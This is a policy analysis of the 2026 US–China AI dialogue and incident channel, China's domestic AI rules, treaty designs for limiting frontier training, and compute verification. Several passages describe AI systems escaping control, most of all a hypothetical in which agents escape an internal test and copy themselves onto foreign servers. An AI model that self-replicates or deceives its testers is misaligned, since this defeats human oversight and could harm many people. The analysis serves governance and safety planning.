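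That spring an AI error had nearly caused a confrontation between the two countries, according to a CNN report retold in Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. American military analysts used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before American and Chinese negotiators met in New York. Wang suspects a connection, but neither government has drawn one, and officials rarely prepare a proposal like this in two days.

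In New York, China's vice-premier He Lifeng spent eight hours with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Bessent said afterwards that the two sides would set up a formal dialogue and an emergency line, and he named runaway AI agents among the main risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. (Officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed.)

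The trade talks already have staff, a calendar and both leaders' attention, so the AI dialogue did not have to wait for a new institution. But a dispute over tariffs could now interrupt the dialogue. The current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

On 24 September, the day the leaders met in Washington, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The White House announced the dialogue and the channel late the next evening, and Beijing announced them on Saturday.

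### Two texts of one agreement

Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on establishing it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
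| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | They agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | They agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

These differences are small, but they extend even to how the two governments described their agreement on vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference in name has no practical effect, since the American term covers all AI.

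More importantly, neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for a warning or obliges the recipient to reply. By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. Wang reports that the two sides disagreed over who should judge whether an incident is a serious threat to national security. Beijing wanted reciprocity and did not want to leave the definition to Washington. Wang adds that the Treasury leads for the United States, while no Chinese office had clearly taken charge of the channel.

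The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists it separately from the AI items. An error like the one over the cargo ship might therefore be handled on a military line, while an escaped commercial model would be handled on the AI channel, and someone has to decide which to use, possibly in the middle of the night.

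In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before they face a crisis. This is the best argument for an agreement with so little detail. Officials who have met several times know whom to call and can settle the missing details later, though the argument holds only if they do.

### What Shenzhen produced

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen talks would advance the new dialogue, and that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, published by The Straits Times (2026)). Such an exchange could be a first step towards common standards.

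Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published a text from the November exchange on AI, and the public has only three partial accounts of it. It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session or counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

- In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The report mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel.
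- Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

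Bessent's account would be the most substantial result if both governments confirmed it, but his wording varied. He first spoke of "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target. Later in the interview he spoke only of launching a major military operation, which would exclude the drone's decision. In November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the commitment in their published accounts. Xi's general remark about human control is much weaker confirmation than those accounts.

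Eight weeks after Washington, the governments had repeated their interest in the subject and added one unwritten understanding about weapons. They had said nothing publicly to show that the channel was working.

### Each side's reasons, and excuses

Bessent thinks the two countries can cooperate on shared dangers while they compete on everything else. He sees no conflict between the military understanding and the AI race. He still calls an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Trump is more reluctant. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, he also said he would not allow strong regulation of superintelligence. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for global competition that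 aggressive joint action is very difficult.

A harsher reading is that each government finds the other convenient. Gilad Abiri's account of countries deregulating to compete with one another supports this reading. Trump cited China's supposed position as support for leaving AI alone, but Xi used the same visit to call for human control, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports. Xi also risks little by making such calls, because nobody will find out whether Beijing would accept limits as long as Washington refuses them.

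A government that cites its rival as a reason not to regulate AI is making an excuse if it would do the same whatever the rival did. Trump opposes even state reporting laws, which would barely reduce the American lead, so Chinese competition can't be his whole reason. China requires its developers to register models regardless of what Washington does, so Beijing doesn't treat American inaction as grounds for having no rules. But neither government has promised to limit frontier training if the other does. If either made that promise publicly, the other would find it harder to blame its rival.

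### China's rules at home

China began by regulating algorithms. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation systems could influence public opinion have had to file details of those systems with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. The 2023 rules for generative AI extended this filing requirement to public chatbots and similar services.

To register, a provider must test its model under technical requirements that Chinese standards officials issued in 2024. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set it should answer, so a provider can't pass by making it refuse everything.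 Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label and a hidden marker in the file.

The regulator has real power over companies. It can demand details of a model's training data and order a provider to suspend its service. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for data violations.

However, the 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so they would not cover a prototype that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, a gap that the EU's AI Act may share. China's rules on cyber incidents fill part of it. Since November 2025, a company that suffers a large enough incident must report it to the provincial internet regulator within four hours, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. The provincial office then has an hour to pass the most serious cases to Beijing. But the threshold depends on harm such as leaked data, interrupted services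 or financial loss, so a company probably wouldn't have to report a model that had deceived its testers without damaging anything.

China may adopt a broader AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in 2023, but the country still has no comprehensive statute. On 3 November 2026 the state economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If legislators take "whole life cycle" literally, the standards will cover training and internal testing as well as public services.

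The same month, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Essays in *Qiushi* are not law, but the Party uses them to tell officials how to think about a subject. If China's leaders believe the warning, they have a reason to restrain their own laboratories whatever Washington does. But one essay is weak evidence that they believe it, and it could also be meant for foreign readers. A life-cycle standard that slowed a Chinese developer would be much stronger evidence.

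### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer notices on a Monday morning that AI agents have escaped from an internal test. They have copied themselves to ten rented servers abroad, several in Guangzhou, and the number of servers doubles every twelve hours. The agents have not hurt anyone. Five things have to happen for the Chinese government to help.

| Link | What it depends on | United States | China |
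|---|---|---|---|
| The developer notices | Company monitoring and home rules that require it | Mostly the company's own framework | Strict for public services, weak for internal tests |
| Its government hears | A home reporting duty | State laws only; loss of control counts only if someone is hurt | Hours, if damage to networks is large enough |
| An official decides to warn | A home mandate and an agreed threshold | Treasury leads; no public threshold | No public office or threshold |
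| The warning reaches the other capital | The international agreement | Promised, details unpublished | Promised, details unpublished |
| The other side acts | Home powers over companies | Requests to cloud companies, court orders | Direct orders to companies |

Noticing can take days, as it did for OpenAI in July. In the example, the developer needs six hours to confirm what has happened.

The company then has to decide whether to tell anyone. California might not require a report, because nobody was hurt. New York's law, if it applied, would give the company 72 hours to tell a state office, which would then have to pass the report to Washington. A responsible company might call the White House on Monday afternoon, but the call would be voluntary, and the company's lawyers and investors might prefer silence that week.

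Next, an official has to decide whether the incident is worth a warning. The threshold matters because there are so many incidents. Wang cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Beijing would soon stop reading the warnings if Washington passed on every case, but a warning sent only after people had died would come too late. The official also has to consider that a rival would learn from the warning that an American model can copy itself and that its developer failed to stop it.

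Sending the warning is the quickest step, if somebody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the two militaries had a line. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but the leaders on that line already controlled the missiles they might need to discuss. In an AI incident, a government may know less about what happened than the company does.

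Finally, Chinese officials have to find the servers in Guangzhou and order the hosting company to switch them off, which they could do quickly. If Chinese agents were instead running on American servers, cloud companies would probably cooperate, and the FBI has used court orders before to remove malicious software from private computers.

Some invented but plausible times illustrate the delay: 6 hours to confirm the escape, 72 for the company's report to reach an official, 12 for a decision, 1 to deliver the warning and 5 for the Chinese response. The total is 96 hours, or eight doublings, and the agents would have spread from ten servers to 2,560. If the warning were delivered instantly, they would still have reached about 2,400. If instead the company reported within four hours, as Chinese rules require for large cyber incidents, the total would be 28 hours and the agents would have reached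 about 50 servers.

Governments can agree to set up a channel without settling domestic accountability, but using the channel depends largely on it. Noticing, reporting and responding to an incident depend on each country's domestic arrangements. The decision to warn the other country depends on both those arrangements and the agreement, and only the delivery of the warning depends wholly on the agreement. Either government could therefore help the channel most by improving reporting inside its own country, which it can do without anyone else's consent.

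The cargo ship is a harder case because the error happened inside the American military, where no developer had to notice it and no reporting law applied. A senior analyst's judgement was the only safeguard that mattered. A channel that relied only on company reports would miss such incidents, which are the most likely to start a fight between the two countries.

### Accountability without courts or voters

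China's government may be better placed than the American one to demand the information needed for a warning. Chinese developers do well enough on the three questions about accountability, since they report to a regulator that judges them by a standard they did not write and can close them down.

The Chinese public has little power to hold the Cyberspace Administration accountable. The agency doubles as the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs. Citizens can sue some government agencies, but the courts work under Party leadership, and a case against a central regulator over national security would have almost no chance. Voters can't remove the officials in charge, who answer instead to their superiors and to the Party's discipline inspectors, who can end their careers.

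This can be a severe form of accountability, but it gives local officials a reason to hide bad news. In April 2003 China's leaders dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing after officials concealed SARS cases. The government then built a system for hospitals to report infections directly to the capital. When a new pneumonia appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials still delayed reports, and police reprimanded doctors who shared warnings. A four-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents could fail in the same way if a provincial office wanted to protect a prized local company.

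Foreign governments have a practical interest in domestic accountability. Beijing can learn about American incidents from company blog posts, lawsuits, resigning employees and CNN, while Washington has far fewer independent ways to learn about Chinese ones. If both governments promised to report every serious incident, China could catch the United States hiding one much more easily than the United States could catch China. Washington would therefore find the agreement harder to trust than Beijing would, even if both governments kept it perfectly.

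American accountability is also incomplete, as the secret framework for vetting models shows, but it gives outsiders more chances to contradict the government than China's does. China could offer something similar on a narrow subject, without holding elections, by letting foreign or international inspectors see selected records. Many states that don't answer to voters already do this for their nuclear plants.

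### Do chip controls help or hinder a deal?

Computer chips are the main thing Washington could offer China in return for limits. Greer kept export controls off the agenda in September, according to Wang. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the controls, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best chip China could still buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200.

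Supporters can argue that the export controls make an agreement more likely. In their view, the controls extend the American lead and give Washington something to trade. They could also make chips easier for inspectors to count if Chinese developers depended on a few foreign suppliers.

Chinese commentators see the controls as an obstacle. 千龙网's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a state-media commentary on the dialogue, argues that technology and trade barriers raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for cooperation. Goldstein and Salib's point about permanent second place also applies.

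The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new restrictions, so the restrictions evidently don't prevent talks. But the meeting is little evidence of whether China would agree to limit training, since that would mean giving up something valuable.

Both sides of this argument usually underestimate how much timing matters. If Chinese factories supplied 20% of the computing power that the country's developers want, lifting the controls would let those developers have five times as much. If the factories supplied 80%, it would add only a quarter. The controls also speed the growth of domestic supply by giving Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, an offer of chips is still useful in a negotiation, but an offer of older chips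 may already be worth little.

Washington also can't take chips back after selling them, while China could abandon a limit on training at any time. One solution is to sell the chips in instalments, issuing a new batch of licences each time inspectors confirm that China is complying with the limit. China would have a continuing reason to comply, and the United States would never risk much at once.

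An American president would have to get such a deal past Congress and the officials who favour tight controls. That became harder in November, when *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive had abruptly resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. In Putnam's terms, the American win-set on chips shrank just as the two governments were beginning to discuss what they might want from each other.

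## Four designs for an international agreement and the order each proposes

Trump and Xi did not discuss what "minimum guardrails" meant, but researchers have been proposing possible answers since 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes an international body that would certify how well each state regulates its AI developers. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes national rules, an international agency, an agreement on chips and a joint project by the United States and its allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence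 Research Institute, which regards such AI as a threat to human survival. Finke assumes a limit of that kind is in place and asks when states should lift it.

| Design | What it certifies or limits | Who checks | What happens to violators | What each state needs at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Certifies states' regulation of civilian AI | An international body checks states; states check companies | Members restrict trade in AI goods and chips | A working regulator and laws restricting trade |
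| Belfield | Sets safeguards for frontier training; controls the best chips | National regulators, then an international agency | They lose access to new chips | Oversight of training runs and data centres |
| Scher and colleagues | Bans large training runs and some research | The US and China, with a joint technical body | Sanctions, then sabotage or force | An agency to police research, penalties, whistleblower protection |
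| Finke | Caps computing power for training, then raises the cap | A new organisation proposes the conditions; members must agree | Mainly damage to their reputation | The means to enforce the cap |

### Certifying states instead of companies

The certification plan copies civil aviation. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to national regulators. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of the international standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. A government that wants its airlines to fly there therefore has to meet those standards.

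Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states that have put common AI standards into law and can enforce them. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. One possible standard would require each state to license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

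This design puts national rules first almost entirely, since an organisation that certifies regulators needs regulators to certify. In 2023 Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI states were starting to regulate and would probably license developers within a few years. The United States still has no federal law that requires AI developers to be licensed. A strict certifier would have to fail the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and the other members would then have to stop importing American AI. They would probably weaken the standard instead.

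Smaller states that can't afford their own inspectors could take the steps in a different order, joining first and building a regulator later or not at all. The organisation could inspect companies for them, and their governments would supply only the legal penalties.

The plan's best idea is to make punishing violators the default. Punishment usually harms the punishing state too, so each state hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. The restrictions would then apply to violators unless members acted together to stop them. Trager and colleagues concede that this stronger version is harder to launch and could unravel if one of the largest markets left.

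The plan intrudes little on sovereignty because states with frontier developers would inspect those companies themselves, which also keeps trade secrets from foreigners. But some standards depend on those secrets. To lower the 10^24 threshold as training methods improve, for example, the organisation has to know how much they have improved. A state could recommend a new figure without explaining it, though Trager and colleagues admit that this would be less persuasive. A rival might well suspect that the state chose the figure more for commercial advantage than for safety.

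The plan also leaves out military AI, because arms control is slow and private firms lead the field. It would not cover an error like the one involving the Chinese cargo ship.

### Chips as the reward for good rules

Belfield also wants states to regulate their own developers, but would have an international agency check some of the work directly, and would offer chips as the reward. The proposal gives each institution its own series of phases, several of which can't begin until another institution has done its part.

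| Phase | What has to come first |
|---|---|
| Developers notify the government of large training runs and later seek approval | National law |
| States agree on common safeguards | National rules and test results to compare |
| The agency checks whether states and companies comply | Agreed safeguards, and the records that national rules produce |
| Chip-making states register the best chips, track their owners and require security features | Cooperation among a few states; no agency |
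| The agency audits data centres | Security features on the chips, which auditors check for tampering |
| Members withhold the best chips from states that don't comply | An agency able to say who complies |

Two lines of work can therefore run in parallel. One leads from national rules to common safeguards and compliance checks, and the other from a chip register to secure chips. The two lines join when auditors enter data centres and again when members decide who may buy chips. By late 2026 the work on safeguards was in trouble, because Belfield had expected the AI summits to write the safeguards and the summits had moved on to other subjects. The chip register does not depend on a summit, and Belfield thinks it could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

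One of the proposed security features would let a government check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for a distance of about 100 km. If a server in Frankfurt gets its answer in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. A chip in Shanghai, nearly 9,000 km away, would need almost 90 milliseconds. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but only if the chip resists tampering, because otherwise someone could copy its secret key to a machine near the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may be congested.

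The reward gives states a continuing reason to comply because chips become outdated quickly. A state that breaks the rules keeps the chips it has already bought but can't buy the next generation, so its developers fall behind. The scheme would also give China a way to regain access to chips, which the current export controls don't. Belfield still expects the agency to consist of American allies at first, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the controls and fears of espionage. Like any offer of chips to China, the reward also loses value as Chinese chip factories catch up.

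Belfield accepts that states without chips may resent a rule that lets only some states have them, as many resent the similar division in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The allied project raises a larger worry about concentrated power. It would begin with a pilot, grow and absorb the remaining projects before seeking agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single state. That may be true for the allies, but Beijing would receive the offer to negotiate after they had pooled their best laboratories, and might think it was being asked to accept a permanently weaker position.

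### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that bans new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would require a licence. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and data to review and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. In the earlier example, the model with 8 billion parameters, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, would need both approvals, and the one with 400 billion would be banned because it used 36 times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

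The treaty also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Its drafters say they dislike this ban but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and a cluster of 16 good chips can supply that in about a week. Without this ban, a cap on computing power would therefore stop working within a few years, or sooner after a breakthrough.

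The United States and China would form the initial Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Its technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The council would also have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, which looks like a serious flaw because either country could veto an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues partly compensate for this by having both countries run their own verification, using satellites and other intelligence, with full access to the technical body's data.

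A state with credible evidence of cheating could also act without the council's permission. It should start with sanctions, but the treaty allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. Other members promise not to retaliate. Such a threat might deter a small country, but between two nuclear powers it is either hard to believe or very dangerous.

Each state would have to create or empower a domestic agency to tell researchers what the treaty forbids and penalise violations, with new statutes where necessary. Because these are treaty obligations, the agreement formally comes first. But Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the treaty, which starts with a joint declaration and research on verification, then moves on to secure channels and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel of September 2026 would belong to this second stage. However,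 the United States could not give reliable notice of training runs because no federal law requires companies to report them beforehand, so even this design needs a domestic reporting duty long before the treaty.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for a halt, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should create it once leaders understand the risk. They think a narrower deal would not be enough, because they estimate that even a joint American–Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody imposed it on other countries.

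The drawback for the other members is that the council could amend the treaty by consensus, so two governments could change every member's obligations without a vote by the rest. The Montreal Protocol could also bind members to decisions they opposed, but they could vote on those decisions.

The objection that the halt would help authoritarian governments is harder to answer. The treaty calls for tracking researchers' jobs and interviewing them about their work. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because an obedient superintelligence could give unrivalled power to whoever controls it, possibly ten people or fewer. They suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards, but their treaty does not require either for the national agency. A state could therefore comply fully even if its agency answered to no court or legislature.

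### What outsiders can see

A halt depends on being able to check compliance. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could break the ban and how soon inspectors should find them. They assume that each Nvidia H100 chip, or its equivalent, performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so 16 of them would need 10^24 / (16 × 10^15) seconds, or about two years, to reach the limit of 10^24 operations.

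| Chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power supply, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power supply, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, informers |
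| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, black-market monitoring, informers |

Outsiders can find big clusters with little help. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines and waste heat are visible from above. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home car chargers. To find a cluster that small, a government needs a law that makes owners register their chips, sellers who keep records, and police who can follow up.

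Inspectors can count new chips at the factory because only a few companies make the most advanced ones, but existing chips are harder to count. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered even 100,000 of them in one place could break the ban in an afternoon.

Inspectors who know where chips are still need to find out what the chips are doing. Training usually requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than answering users' questions does, so inspectors could fit network cables that are too slow for training but fast enough for answering questions. They could also make the operator declare each job, then rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results. Both methods require access to the building, and the second also requires honest company records to sample from. Scher and colleagues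 don't trust today's chips to report their own activity, and would keep inspectors on site until better chips exist.

Satellite photographs can show almost nothing of AI research, so verification depends on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. Their treaty provides for interviews, embedded evaluators from the United States and China in high-risk organisations, and strong protection for whistleblowers, which includes cancelling confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offering asylum to them and their families. In a state where courts can't protect someone who reports a secret government laboratory, asylum may be the only protection that works, and only for people who can leave the country.

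In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much by themselves. If models could do so, inspectors would have to monitor how they were used as well as what companies trained. A year later, according to Amodei, AI was speeding up its own development. A treaty signed now would therefore need more intrusive checks than the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and would rely even more on company records.

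### When should a limit end?

Finke examined eight treaties and treaty systems, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified conditions for ending its restrictions. Their exit provisions mostly covered how a single state could leave. Finke therefore compared possible conditions for raising a cap on AI training. He asked whether each condition would reflect the actual danger, whether states could verify it, how much sovereignty it would leave them, and whether it had worked before.

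Conditions that are easy to verify tend to be poor measures of the danger. Everyone can tell when a fixed date has arrived, but it may arrive before the safety research is ready, and developers could use the wait to prepare to race. A long period without AI accidents is weak evidence that stronger models would be safe, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one. Progress in safety research would be the best guide, if states could agree on how to measure it. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for some 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

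Nobody can yet write a good condition, so Finke has the new organisation write the conditions while the cap is already in force. This first stage ends when the members accept the organisation's conditions. If they can't agree within five years, they can extend the agreement once or let it end.

Under that default, a government that wants to resume racing could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of members could decide instead, which would help only if that government were not among them. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has the opposite default. It has no end date, and either the United States or China could block a higher limit indefinitely. A state will prefer Finke's version if it fears being cheated and the open-ended treaty if it fears superintelligence.

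The two designs also set different terms for leaving. Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He chose four months because the fastest builder of a frontier data centre took about that long, and members need time to respond if an outsider starts one. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. States might be more willing to sign Finke's agreement because it is easier to leave, but they could rely less on their rivals staying in it.

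### Conditions in place of a fixed order

Scher and colleagues give states 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to declare their chip clusters, but include no article on what brings it into force. A conditional commitment would fill that gap. The treaty could be written to bind no state until both the United States and China had ratified it, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only after enough states had ratified it. Either legislature could then ratify first without restraining its own country's developers before the other's.

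The later steps could be conditional too. Each country could open its clusters of more than 10,000 chips to inspectors, move on to those above 1,000 only once the other had also opened its largest clusters, and so on down the table. The first exchange would carry most of the risk, because a few huge sites hold most of the chips, but it would also be the easiest for outsiders to check. By the time the two governments reached the clusters that satellites can't see, each would have less to lose if the other cheated. This works only while small clusters remain weak, so the ban on research into more efficient training would have to start before the final step.

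The designs also suggest different answers about who decides whether another state has met a condition. Trager and colleagues would leave it to an independent organisation and Belfield to an agency, while Scher and colleagues expect Washington and Beijing each to insist on judging for itself. For a limit on frontier training, it seems most realistic to expect each government to judge for itself. But a government that does so can always find the evidence insufficient, or never decide, as happened with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A legislature could borrow the idea of making enforcement the default. Its law could say in advance what evidence counts, and bring the limit into force when that evidence arrives unless legislators pass a new law to stop it.

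Conversely, an early agreement could include a condition that encourages better national rules. In Finke's scheme, members could raise the cap only for states whose regulators had passed the kind of audit that Trager and colleagues propose. Developers who wanted to train larger models would then have a reason to lobby for a competent regulator at home. The auditors would have to be independent of the largest members, because if the United States and China both wanted to resume training, each would be tempted to pass the other's regulator.

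## How long rules and agreements take, set against the pace of AI

None of the treaties in the earlier cases took effect within two years of the first formal talks. The table gives dates for the main measures in those cases, and its last column shows the number of months from the first formal proposal, or the opening of talks, to the first binding duty.

| Form | Measure | First proposal or talks | Adoption | First binding duty | Months |
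|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Seoul company commitments | Not public | May 2024 | None; frameworks promised by February 2025 | 9 from signing to the promised date |
| Voluntary accord | US–China incident channel | May 2026 | September 2026 | None | 4 to the announcement |
| Voluntary accord | White House Accord | Not public | September 2026 | None; auditors promised by December 2026 | 3 from signing to the promised date |
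| Executive measure | Order on early access to models | May 2026 | June 2026 | None | 1 to signing |
| Executive measure | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Not public | June 2026 | June 2026 | 0 from issue |
| Statute | US Atomic Energy Act | October 1945 | August 1946 | August 1946 | 10 |
| Statute | California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| Statute | New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
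| Statute | EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 52 |
| Regulators' agreement | Basel Accord | January 1987 | July 1988 | December 1990, through national rules | 47 |
| Treaty | UN control of atomic energy | June 1946 | Never | None | Talks suspended after 41 |
| Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 55 |
| Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | April 1972 | March 1975 | 68 |
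| Treaty | Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | September 1987 | July 1989 | 31 |
| Treaty | Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | September 2024 | None by October 2026 | 54 so far |

Fifteen cases that happen to resemble AI policy can't yield a meaningful average, and the starting dates are debatable. SB 53 took 23 months if counted from California's first attempt at a frontier AI law in February 2024. The Montreal Protocol's 31 months would become seven and a half years if counted from January 1982, when governments first met to discuss an ozone treaty.

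Whether a rule is a law or a treaty explains less of the difference in speed than one might expect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took almost as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and much longer than the Montreal Protocol. Twenty-seven governments and a parliament had to agree on them, so the process was rather like negotiating a treaty. New York and California each needed only one legislature and a governor to pass their AI laws.

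Much of the delay in these treaties came after negotiators had agreed on the text. Delegates agreed on the Montreal Protocol in nine months, but its first limit didn't apply for another 22. The Biological Weapons Convention took 33 months to negotiate and another 35 to take effect. Speeding up only the negotiations would therefore leave much of the delay in place.

### How fast AI is moving

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, above that trend and five points above the previous record. At the trend rate, a five-point gain would have taken about four months.

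A high score on the index does not mean a model can do a job as well as an employer would expect. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch tried Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of its staff. The index is still useful here because it lets readers compare a delay in months with progress in points.

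Between August and October 2026, a small team from METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic studying why progress has sped up. It reviewed the company's internal test results, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

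Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the METR team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A government would need that evidence to know how long it had to pass a law, but no federal statute entitles the US government to it.

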